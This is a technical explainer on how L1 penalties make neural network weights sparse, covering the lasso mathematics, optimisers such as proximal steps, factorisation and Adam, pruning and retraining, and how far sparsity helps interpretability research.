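# L1 regularisation as a way to make neural networks sparse and interpretable, and its limits

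## Weights, penalties and what makes a network interpretable

L1 regularisation is a way of training a neural network so that many of its connections end up with a weight of zero. It adds the sum of the absolute values of the network's weights, multiplied by a constant, to the quantity that training minimises. Statisticians use the same penalty in linear regression, where they call it the lasso. Engineers have long valued sparse networks because they need less memory and computing time. Researchers who want to understand what a network computes value them because a network with few connections has less to explain. L1 is the simplest tool these researchers have, and they use it as a baseline for more elaborate ones. How much it helps them depends on several different things that people tend to lump together as "sparse".

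### A small network and how training changes it

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained a network with four inputs and two outputs to compute y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. Since y₁ depends only on x₂ and x₄, and y₂ only on x₁ and x₃, two smaller, separate networks could do the same job. The training data contain only input values, drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the corresponding outputs, with no label marking this split.

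A network of this kind consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron might have weights 1, 0, 2 and −0.5 on the four inputs and a bias of 0.1. For the inputs 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, the total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.4. Because the second weight is zero, x₂ has no effect on this neuron, and a diagram of the network could leave out the line from x₂ to it.

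Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the standard "fully connected" design every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. With a single hidden layer of six neurons between the four inputs and the two outputs, the network has 4 × 6 = 24 weights going into the hidden layer and 6 × 2 = 12 coming out, 36 in all. The number of weights between two adjacent layers is the product of their sizes, so two layers of a thousand neurons each have a million weights between them.

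Training starts with random weights, so the network's outputs are wrong at first. The training loss measures the error, which for the two formulas is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Gradient descent reduces the loss in many small steps. At each step it computes how fast the loss rises as each weight increases (the gradient), then moves the weight slightly in the opposite direction. If a weight is 0.40, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.40 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.38. Liu and colleagues ran 20,000 of these steps.

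Nothing in this procedure favours a sparse network. A weight of 0.03 linking x₁ to the part of the network that computes y₁ does little harm to the predictions, particularly if another small weight cancels its effect, so training puts little pressure on it to shrink to zero.

### A price on weights

A penalty supplies such a reason. Training now minimises

total loss = training loss + λ × penalty,

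where the penalty is a number computed from the weights alone and λ, the penalty strength, sets how much it counts. In effect every weight has a price, and a connection survives only if it improves the predictions by enough to cover its cost. Three ways of setting the price matter here. L0 is the number of weights that are not zero. L1 is the sum of their absolute values, Σ|w|. L2, as a penalty, is the sum of their squares, Σw². (Mathematicians usually reserve the name "L2 norm" for the square root of that sum.) The following table works them out for a list of five weights and for two ways of changing it.

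| Weights | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 0.5, −0.1, 0 | 4 | 4.6 | 10.26 |
| The same, with −0.1 set to 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.25 |
| The same as the first row, with 3 halved to 1.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.51 |

Under L2, almost all of the penalty comes from the largest weight. Halving that weight reduces the penalty by 6.75, whereas removing the smallest weight reduces it by 0.01, so L2 shrinks large weights but does very little to eliminate small ones. *Towards Rapid Constitutive Model Discovery from Multi-Modal Data* (2026), a paper on modelling the behaviour of materials, makes the same distinction between L2, which penalises large weights but does not induce sparsity, and L1, which pushes weights that contribute little towards zero. L1 can push a weight all the way to zero because it penalises each unit of weight equally, whether the weight is large or small.

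L0 counts nonzero weights, so it is the most direct penalty for someone who wants few connections. But gradient descent has no slope to follow, because moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.49 doesn't change the count. An alternative is to impose a count directly instead of penalising it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this for small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. L1 is the more convenient compromise, since it has a slope almost everywhere and still produces zeros.

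*Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* (2026) describes networks that learn a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material. The formula combines many small learned functions, each scaled by an amplitude, and spurious terms with small amplitudes make it hard to interpret. An L1 penalty on the amplitudes and an extra training step that sets the smallest ones exactly to zero remove these terms.

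Choosing λ is also a compromise, because too small a value leaves unnecessary connections in place and too large a value removes connections that the task needs. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that as a network becomes sparser, its accuracy on new data typically improves a little at first, because the smaller network has less room to learn noise. Accuracy then holds roughly steady over a long range and finally drops quickly.

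### Sparse weights and sparse activity

So far "sparse" has referred to weights, but much of the literature also uses the word for activations. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers apply L1 penalties to both. Weight sparsity means that most connections are zero, and the same ones are zero for every input. Activation sparsity means that most neurons output zero on any given input, but which ones do so varies with the input. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* classifies the first as "model" sparsity and the second as "ephemeral" sparsity.

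Weight sparsity and activation sparsity do not imply each other. A neuron connected to every input can still output zero on nine out of ten examples, and a neuron with only two connections can be active on every example. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that extreme weight sparsity cannot account for the activation sparsity in trained models, because every neuron in these models is active for some example.

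Weight sparsity and activation sparsity also have different causes. Some activation sparsity results from the choice of activation function, since ReLU turns every negative input into zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) distinguishes this inherent sparsity from sparsity that engineers induce on purpose, for example by adding a term to the loss that penalises dense activity. An L1 penalty on activations is one such term. It sums |a| over the neurons' outputs a and averages the result over training examples, whereas the weight penalty sums |w| over the connections and doesn't involve the examples. A network's weights and activations can differ greatly in sparsity. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, compared with one activation in four.

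### What interpretability researchers are looking for

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) defines interpretability as any method that helps people understand why a model produced a given output. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most concerned with individual weights, tries to reverse engineer the model's computation. OpenAI hopes this will eventually support better oversight of AI systems and give early warning of unsafe behaviour, but concedes that it has so far been less immediately useful than reading the explanations that models write as they reason.

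Reverse engineering the network with four inputs would mean finding out which neurons matter and what each computes, for example that one contributes to x₂² and another to the sum x₁ + x₃. It would also mean recognising that the network consists of two parallel parts that can be studied separately. Such a division matters more in larger networks, because nobody can hold millions of weights in mind at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats splitting the system into simpler pieces that people can study in relative isolation as a necessary first step in reverse engineering. It adds that the obvious pieces, such as neurons or whole layers, do not always correspond to individual, interpretable computations.

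One candidate for a better piece is the circuit, the subset of neurons and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues popularised the term in *Zoom In* (2020). They traced circuits by hand in an image classifier and found, for instance, curve detectors built from simpler detectors for lines and earlier curves. Gao and colleagues tested the idea. One of their models has to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and they isolated a circuit of 12 nodes (single neurons and similar units) and nine connections for this task. With every other node frozen at its average activation, the circuit still did the job almost perfectly. When they instead removed the few nodes in their circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed.

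Circuits are harder to trace where neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which cannot be considered separately. Removing connections helps only partly, because those that remain may be just as ambiguous.

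The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping patterns of activity. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect by training small networks to compress 20 features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more than five, with some interference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that rarity matters because, when few features are present in any one input, most of the potential interference never happens.

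Elhage and colleagues also hypothesised that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparse ones, though they say it is unclear how far results from toy models carry over. If a dense network is a compressed version of a sparse one, training the sparse one directly might avoid the compression. Gao and colleagues reason similarly, and add that spreading one concept over many neurons becomes difficult when each neuron has only a few connections.

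### From few connections to understanding

Interpretability researchers use L1 in the hope that penalising weights will leave a network with few connections, that having few connections will divide it into separate parts, and that those parts can be understood. OpenAI's version is that a network will be easier to understand if each neuron has only a few dozen connections, which it calls "the central research bet of our work". Liu and colleagues are similarly cautious about the last step, writing that interpretability "may become much easier" if a network decomposes into modules. Each step needs its own test, because a network can pass one and fail the next.

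Sparsity is easier to check than interpretability, because it only requires counting the weights that are zero and confirming that the predictions have not suffered. Drawings of a network can still mislead. Liu and colleagues draw their networks as connectivity graphs, in which the thickness of each line shows the size of the weight. They note that these graphs include every weight, but the drawings look sparse because the eye cannot pick out very thin lines.

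The second step does not follow from the first. If 18 of the earlier network's 36 weights survive, they can form two separate parts, with three hidden neurons that read x₂ and x₄ and feed y₁, and three that read x₁ and x₃ and feed y₂. If one neuron in the first group then reads x₁ in place of x₄, through a weight of the same size, L0 and L1 do not change, but the parts are no longer separate. The training loss need not correct this, even though y₁ does not depend on x₁, because stray contributions can cancel before they reach the output. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that, even on the very simple task of copying each input to the matching output, simple networks trained with L1 had sparse wiring that did not divide into modules. A different penalty did produce modules, with dense connections inside each, so separate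 parts do not require sparse wiring throughout either.

Other experiments give L1 more support. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on five arithmetic rules at once and found that an L1 penalty encouraged compact sets of weights, each serving mainly one rule. They based this on three separate measurements rather than on the number of zeros: how many weights each set contained, how well the set performed its own rule with the other weights switched off, and how strongly the weights' influence was concentrated on particular rules. These measurements did not always change together. A mild penalty greatly improved performance on the set's own rule but left the sets about the same size, and only a stronger penalty made them much smaller.

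A part of a network can be small and separate and still be hard to explain. Gao and colleagues use the number of connections in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability, but they acknowledge that it does not fully capture what people ordinarily mean by the word. In their circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread across several nodes that also do other work.

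## How an L1 penalty sets weights to zero

L1 adds the same penalty for every unit of a weight's magnitude, so if a connection improves the predictions only slightly, the total loss is lowest when its weight is zero. The mathematics is simplest for a single weight and carries over to whole networks, but ordinary gradient descent brings these weights close to zero without making them exactly zero.

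### The case of one weight

Suppose that all the weights but one stay fixed, and that the training loss depends on the remaining weight w as ½(w − a)². The loss is lowest at w = a, so training without a penalty would settle on a. (The ½ only keeps the slope tidy: the slope of ½(w − a)² is w − a.) With an L1 penalty, training minimises

½(w − a)² + λ|w|.

When w is positive, |w| equals w and the total has slope w − a + λ. This is zero at w = a − λ, which is a positive number only if a is greater than λ. When w is negative, the slope is w − a − λ, which is zero at w = a + λ, and that is a negative number only if a is less than −λ. If a lies anywhere between −λ and λ, the total falls as w approaches zero from either side, so the minimum is at zero itself. A single formula covers all these cases:

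w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. It moves every weight towards zero by λ, and a weight that would cross zero stops there.

With an L2 penalty of ½λw², the slope of the total is w − a + λw, which is zero at w = a/(1 + λ). The table below compares the two penalties for λ = 0.3.

| Value without a penalty (a) | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
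| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |

L2 divides every weight by 1.3, so a nonzero weight stays nonzero. L1 subtracts 0.3 and stops at zero, so the smallest weight, which is less than 0.3, becomes zero. In that last row, raising w from 0 to 0.1 would reduce the training loss by 0.015, from 0.02 to 0.005, but would add 0.03 to the L1 penalty, so the total would rise. Under L2, the same change adds only 0.0015 to the penalty, so the total falls. A drawback of L1 is that it also shrinks the weights that remain, taking 0.3 off even the largest one, which is clearly important for the task.

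The difference also shows up in gradient descent, where a penalty's slope determines how much it shrinks a weight at each step. The slope of λ|w| is λ for any positive weight, whether it is 5 or 0.005, while the slope of ½λw² is λw, which shrinks with the weight. Take a weight of 1.0 that has no effect on the predictions, with λ = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1. L1 subtracts 0.03 at each step, leaving 0.01 after 33 steps. L2 multiplies the weight by 0.97 at each step, leaving 0.37 after 33 steps and 0.05 after 100.

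A similar condition holds for real networks, although their training loss is not a simple parabola. A weight at zero stays there if the slope of the training loss at that point is smaller in magnitude than the penalty strength λ, because a small move in either direction would then increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss. A weight therefore moves away from zero only if doing so initially reduces the training loss by at least λ per unit of weight.

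### Why the zeros lie at corners

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) describes the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". The lasso minimises the squared error of a linear model while keeping the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients at or below a limit t. For every t, there is a λ for which an L1 penalty gives the same solution. Tibshirani wanted to combine the interpretability of subset selection with the stability of ridge regression, the statistical name for an L2 penalty. Subset selection keeps some input variables and drops the rest, but a small change in the data can produce a very different model. Ridge regression is more stable but sets no coefficient to zero.

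With two weights, the L1 limit |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ t defines a square whose corners lie on the w₁ and w₂ axes, where one of the weights is zero. The corresponding L2 limit, on w₁² + w₂², defines a disc. The weights that fit the data best normally lie outside the permitted region, surrounded by elliptical contours of equal loss. The solution is the point where an expanding contour first touches the region. This point is often a corner of the square, but the disc has no corners, so a contour rarely touches it where a weight is zero.

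In the table, the best values without a limit are 1.0 and 0.2. If the loss is the sum of the two parabolas, its contours are circles and the solution is the permitted point nearest to (1.0, 0.2). For a square with t = 0.7, this is the corner (0.7, 0), which matches the result of soft thresholding with λ = 0.3. If the first best value stays at 1.0, any second value between −0.3 and 0.3 leads to the same corner. For a disc, the nearest point lies on the straight line from (1.0, 0.2) to the origin, so the weights keep their ratio of five to one. A weight therefore ends up at zero only if its best value was exactly zero.

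Tibshirani tried the lasso on data from men who were about to have their prostates removed, using eight clinical measures to predict the level of a protein in the blood. The lasso kept three measures: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Subset selection chose the same three. A doctor can interpret this result because each measure already means something on its own.

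### Why the choice of axes matters

The corners of the L1 constraint region lie on the axes, so what L1 removes depends on which quantities the axes represent. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). This raises the L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values, from 1 to about 1.41, but leaves the L2 penalty, the sum of squares, at 1. No rotation changes the L2 penalty. *Decoupled Weight Decay for Any p Norm* (Outmezguine and Levi, 2024) gives this as the reason that L2 does not produce sparse networks. For weights of a given overall size, the L2 penalty is the same in every direction, including those in which some weights are zero.

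Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, needs fewer training examples with an L1 penalty when most inputs are irrelevant. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. With an L2 penalty, logistic regression is rotationally invariant, meaning that rotating all the inputs in both training and testing leaves its predictions unchanged. For any method with this property, there are problems where the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even if only one input matters. Such a method treats all directions alike and must, in effect, search all of them, while an L1 penalty favours solutions that use only a few of the original inputs.

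In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples and a single relevant input, the L1 classifier's error stayed low even with 1,000 inputs in total. The L2 classifier's error quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing, as the number of inputs grew. L1 also did better when three inputs were relevant, and when every input carried some information but most carried very little.

Ng's list of rotationally invariant methods includes neural networks trained in the usual way, provided that their random starting weights have no preferred direction. An L1 penalty on the first layer removes this invariance by favouring weights that use few individual inputs. In later layers, rotating the activations already makes some difference, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and L1 adds a penalty for reading from many neurons. Suppose a concept corresponds to the activity of one neuron, and the next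 layer reads it through a weight of 1. If the signal is rotated so that the concept is spread evenly over ten neurons, reading it takes ten weights of about 0.32. The L2 penalty is the same for both arrangements, but the L1 penalty is about 3.2 times as large for the second. This helps a researcher who hopes to find one concept per neuron, but it is less useful where the individual units have little meaning, as with the pixels of a photograph.

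### From small weights to exact zeros

Training still has to find the minimum of the penalised loss. The simplest approach is to add the penalty to the loss and let gradient descent treat it like any other term. But |w| has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Yun, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A General Family of Stochastic Proximal Gradient Methods for Deep Learning*, note that standard software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow essentially ignores the kink and uses the slope on whichever side of zero the weight is. They warn that this can slow training and make weights oscillate.

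The weight with a = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, whose correct value is zero, behaves this way. Suppose it has reached 0.008 and the step size is 0.1. The training loss has slope 0.008 − 0.2 = −0.192 and the penalty has slope 0.3, so the total slope is 0.108 and the new weight is 0.008 − 0.0108 = −0.0028, which overshoots zero. The slope of the penalty is now −0.3, which has the same sign as the slope of the training loss, so the next step moves the weight up to 0.0475. It then decreases slowly until it overshoots again.

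The usual remedy is a proximal step, which *Auto-Sizing Neural Networks* (2015) describes as alternating between improving the training loss and improving the penalty. An ordinary gradient step on the training loss alone first moves the weight from 0.008 to 0.0272. Soft thresholding then moves the weight towards zero by the step size times λ, here 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, stopping at zero. Since 0.0272 is smaller than 0.03, the weight becomes exactly zero. The next gradient step moves it to 0.02, which is also below 0.03, so thresholding returns it to zero. The following table shows both methods from the same starting weight.

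| Step | Penalty added to the gradient | Proximal step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | −0.0028 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0327 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0195 | 0 |

The two methods differ only once the weight reaches zero. In practice, training is also noisy, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) points out that with plain SGD steps, a weight is unlikely ever to equal exactly zero, even if it comes close. *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same reason for adding a proximal step to networks with a lasso penalty. With proximal steps, an unusual batch can still briefly move a weight away from zero, but the weight can return to exactly zero afterwards.

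Many researchers use a simpler method, removing weights below a cutoff after training. In the example, a cutoff of 0.05 would remove the weight at any point in its cycle, but it would also remove a weight with a = 0.34, whose correct value under the penalty is 0.04. The cutoff, like λ, therefore affects which connections remain. A smaller step size reduces the jitter and allows a lower cutoff. Fixing the number of nonzero weights directly, as Gao and colleagues did for their language models, avoids the problem.

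### Writing each weight as a product

A third approach removes the kink altogether. It replaces each weight w with the product of two numbers, w = u·v, and applies an L2 penalty, λ(u² + v²), to these factors. Many pairs of factors give the same weight. For w = 0.36, the factors 0.9 and 0.4 cost 0.97λ, while 0.6 and 0.6 cost 0.72λ. To find the cheapest pair in general, the penalty can be rewritten as

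λ(u² + v²) = λ(|u| − |v|)² + 2λ|u·v|.

The last term equals 2λ|w| whatever the factors are. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero when the factors are equally large. The lowest possible penalty for a given weight is therefore 2λ|w|, an L1 penalty of twice the strength, and training on the factors moves towards it because nothing else in the loss depends on how the weight is split. The total is smooth everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can handle it. (Neighbouring layers of a ReLU network can trade size in a similar way, which complicates what L1 does across layers.)

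Near zero, a factorised weight shrinks smoothly instead of jittering. In the running example, with the factors equal and the penalty set to match an L1 strength of 0.3, each step reduces the weight by a little over 2%. It falls from 0.02 to below 0.000001 in about 500 steps and never changes sign. It doesn't reach exactly zero, but it becomes so small that almost any cutoff would count it as zero.

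Statisticians had already used this identity for linear models. Ziyin and Wang (2023) proved that it also holds for neural networks, where the factorised loss and the L1 loss have matching minima, including local minima where training might get stuck. They first compared the two losses on a lasso problem with a known solution. Their factorised method, spred, found the correct solution at every penalty strength. Gradient descent on the L1 loss itself never reached a sparse solution, even with the best of four step sizes.

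They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Spred could remove all but one in 500 weights and the network still classified more than 90% of the images correctly, compared with 93% for the full network. The other methods, including plain L1 followed by a cutoff, needed at least five times as many weights to reach that accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, spred kept accuracy above 70% with about a tenth as many weights as the earlier methods. Each training step took only about 5% longer, although spred replaces each weight with two numbers.

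Ziyin and Wang also used spred to pick out relevant genes in six medical datasets, which average about 300 examples and 40,000 inputs each. On one breast cancer dataset, a network with plain L1 classified 18% of cases correctly, and the spred version classified 47% correctly. The spred version also included a linear model, which the plain L1 version did not, so the optimiser may not account for all of the difference. The lasso and image experiments isolate the optimiser's effect better. Ziyin and Wang stress that spred is only a way of minimising an L1 penalty, so it cannot do better than L1 allows.

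In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested whether plain L1 only leaves small weights that a cutoff could remove, or finds worse networks. They trained LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, at 100 penalty strengths. Without a cutoff, plain L1 with SGD gave poor sparsity, while the factorised network reached 80% accuracy with about one weight in 350. Removing the smallest weights from both networks closed much of the gap, but plain L1 still needed twice as many weights as the factorised network for the same accuracy.

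Their method also allows more than two factors. With D factors, penalising the average of their squares amounts to a penalty of λ|w|^(2/D). Two factors give L1, while three give |w|^(2/3), which is closer to L0's count of connections because it rises more steeply near zero and more gently for large weights. On Fashion-MNIST, three factors gave networks up to four times sparser than two at the same accuracy. The next table shows the number of weights in the full network divided by the number remaining, on five benchmarks, with accuracy at most five percentage points below the full network's. The comparison method, magnitude pruning, trains a network without an L1 penalty and then removes its smallest weights.

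| Network and dataset | Two factors (L1) | Three factors | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 156 |
| LeNet-5, Kuzushiji-MNIST | 52 | 75 | 22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 211 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 37 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 60 |

L1 is much better than magnitude pruning on three of the five benchmarks when it is properly minimised. It is slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST and no better on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most varied photographs. When Kolb and colleagues allowed a loss of ten points on Tiny ImageNet, magnitude pruning was ahead, 133 to 99. Poor optimisation explains some of L1's bad reputation in deep learning, but these results suggest it does not explain all of it.

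Matching minima do not guarantee that factorised training will find the sparse ones. If both factors of a weight are zero, neither gets a gradient from the training loss, so the weight can never recover. Kolb and colleagues therefore avoid starting any factorised weight at zero. They also found that the standard way of choosing random starting weights failed with more than two factors and often with two, although Ziyin and Wang had used it successfully. In one test with four factors, a large initial step size removed 99.4% of the weights, while a very small one gave the same accuracy but no sparse solution.

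Even a weight that starts far from zero can have trouble crossing it. In *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a weight written as a power of a single number, such as w = y³, which starts at −1 when its best value is 1. As y approaches zero its gradient vanishes, so with an ordinary small step size it never crosses zero. Giving each weight its own step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient solves the problem. This method produced sparser ResNets than L1 on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet dataset, without losing accuracy. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025) likewise derives a new optimiser step from the way factorised weights move during training.

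### What Adam does to the penalty

Adam, one of the most common optimisers in deep learning, also gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. This shrinks the steps of weights with typically large gradients and enlarges the steps of weights with typically small ones.

When the loss includes an L1 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient, together with the training gradient, by the typical size of the weight's recent gradients, so the pull towards zero is no longer the same for all weights. With a step size of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the penalty moves a weight by about 0.00001 per step if its training gradients fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 1, and by about 0.0007 if the typical size is 0.01. For a weight with no training gradient, Adam divides λ by itself,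 so the weight moves by 0.001 per step whatever λ is, reaches zero quickly and then overshoots.

These differences affect how fast the weights shrink more than where they end up. Adam divides the training gradient and the penalty's gradient by the same number, so the two still balance at the same point. That point changes if Adam divides only the training gradient and the penalty is applied separately, as weight decay is in AdamW, a common variant of Adam. (Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which for plain gradient descent is the same as an L2 penalty.) With an L1 penalty applied this way, a weight with typical gradients of 1 faces an effective penalty 100 times as strong as a weight with typical gradients of 0.01. Two experiments with the same λ can therefore apply quite different penalties.

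A proximal step needs a similar correction. Yun and colleagues show that the amount subtracted from each weight after an Adam step should be the step size times λ, divided by the same number that Adam used for that weight. *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2021) extends the idea to penalties that remove whole groups of weights together. Yun and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lasso problem with 500 coefficients, only ten of them nonzero, starting from random values. It identified the right ten, while an earlier method, which computes the proximal solution but moves only part of the way towards it, produced no exact zeros. On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, their version of L1 was more accurate than the plain one with similar or greater sparsity, though it did not converge faster.

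Outmezguine and Levi shrink the weights separately from Adam's division. For L1, they divide each weight after each Adam step by 1 + ηλ/|w|, where η is the step size and |w| is the weight's previous size. The divisor grows as the weight shrinks, so the weight approaches zero smoothly instead of bouncing around it. The same method works for powers of |w| other than 1. With the best power for each case, they removed 94.4% of the weights of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 89.9% of those of a small language model, while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. They counted a weight as removed only if it was smaller than 10⁻¹³, so these percentages don't depend on a generous cutoff. On the ResNet at 90% sparsity, repeatedly deleting small weights during ordinary AdamW training was slightly more accurate, at 94.2% against 93.8%.

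*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the choice between Adam and AdamW also matters for factorised weights. It uses a simplified stand-in for Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient. If the L2 penalty on the two factors is part of the loss, it still acts as an L1 penalty on the weight. If AdamW's weight decay shrinks the factors instead, it acts as a penalty on |w|^(3/2). The pull of this penalty is proportional to the square root of the weight's magnitude, so it fades near zero and no longer pushes the weight all the way there.

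The difference arises because a small factor normally weakens the training gradient and the decay equally, so their ratio stays constant. Using only the gradient's sign restores the gradient to full strength but leaves the decay weak. More factors reduce the effect, but in theory it takes infinitely many to get back to L1. In an experiment on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, AdamW made the weights sparser only with a very large number of factors and strong weight decay. Factorising a network to apply L1 and then training it with AdamW's default kind of weight decay therefore minimises a different penalty.

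## Which connections survive the penalty

To help someone understand a network, its nonzero weights should be few, they should be the ones the task depends on, and their sizes should reflect how much each one matters. Suppose the correct weights for a neuron with five inputs are 1, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Training might end with 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, which are the right connections with the wrong strengths. It might also end with 0, 0, 0.8, 0 and 0, which is sparser but keeps the wrong connection.

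Statisticians call the set of nonzero weights the support. In *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, Zou (2006) describes an ideal method, an "oracle procedure", which, given enough data, finds the right support and estimates the weights as accurately as if the support had been known from the start. L1 often falls short of this ideal, even in linear regression, where the right answer is well defined.

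### Shrinkage and refitting

L1 takes the same amount off every surviving weight, which changes their relative strengths. In the example, suppose noise in the training data gives the weights on the three irrelevant inputs best values of up to 0.3. Setting λ to 0.3 removes those connections but also reduces the relevant weights from 1 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.1. The first connection was 2.5 times as strong as the second and is now seven times as strong, so the second input looks almost unimportant.

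A smaller λ distorts the weights less but leaves unwanted connections in place. For example, a network without a penalty might correctly estimate a relevant weight at 1 but, because of noise, estimate an irrelevant weight at 0.3 instead of 0. If the two inputs are independent and vary equally, the extra prediction error on new data is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, which is 0.09. The error is also 0.09 with λ = 0.3, which removes the irrelevant connection but makes the relevant weight 0.3 too small. The lowest error, 0.045, comes at λ = 0.15, which leaves the irrelevant connection with a weight of 0.15. Zou cites a proof that, for the lasso more generally, the λ that predicts best lets in many irrelevant inputs. Choosing λ by accuracy on new data is therefore likely to leave some unnecessary connections.

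The usual remedy is to train with the penalty, delete the weights at or near zero, and retrain the remaining ones without the penalty. In the example, this restores 0.7 to 1 and 0.1 to 0.4. However, retraining can't bring back a connection that was wrongly deleted.

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) popularised this sequence of training, pruning and retraining in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. With retraining, accuracy began to fall only when about a tenth of the connections remained, compared with about a third without retraining.

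Han and colleagues also compared L1 with L2. Networks trained with L1 were more accurate immediately after pruning, because L1 had already pushed more weights close to zero. After retraining, networks trained with L2 were more accurate. They explain that pushing weights towards zero has no further benefit once pruning is over. But this can't be the whole reason, since using L1 before pruning and L2 during retraining did not beat using L2 throughout.

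A recent comparison also favours L2. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes networks of about 50,000 weights that approximate a mathematical test function, so that a solver can search the network for the function's optimum. Pruning makes the search faster but the approximation less accurate. L2 matched or beat L1 on this trade-off for all three network shapes, whether pruning removed single weights or whole neurons. Both comparisons measure how well the pruned networks perform, not whether they keep the right connections.

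The retraining schedule matters too. Han and colleagues retrained AlexNet with a step size one hundredth of the original, an approach known as fine-tuning. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) reports better results from learning-rate rewinding, which repeats the original training schedule after pruning, with the same step sizes and number of passes through the data (*Rethinking Weight Decay For Efficient Neural Network Pruning*, 2020).

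### Ties between identical inputs

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and their weights to a neuron in the next layer must sum to 1. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5 all produce the same output and have an L1 penalty of 1. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proved that the L1 penalty is the same for every such split as long as neither weight is negative. The L2 penalty is lowest only for the even split, where it is 0.5, compared with 1 when all the weight is on one neuron.

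With L1, the result depends on the starting weights. When two weights receive the same gradient from the training loss, the penalty also pulls on them equally, so the difference between them stays constant while both are positive. If they start at 0.2 and 0.1 and λ is 0.1, they end at 0.5 and 0.4, and both connections survive although one would be enough. A proximal step doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same amount from each weight. Other algorithms choose between solutions just as arbitrarily. Breheny notes in lecture slides that coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, can give different lasso solutions depending on the order of the inputs.

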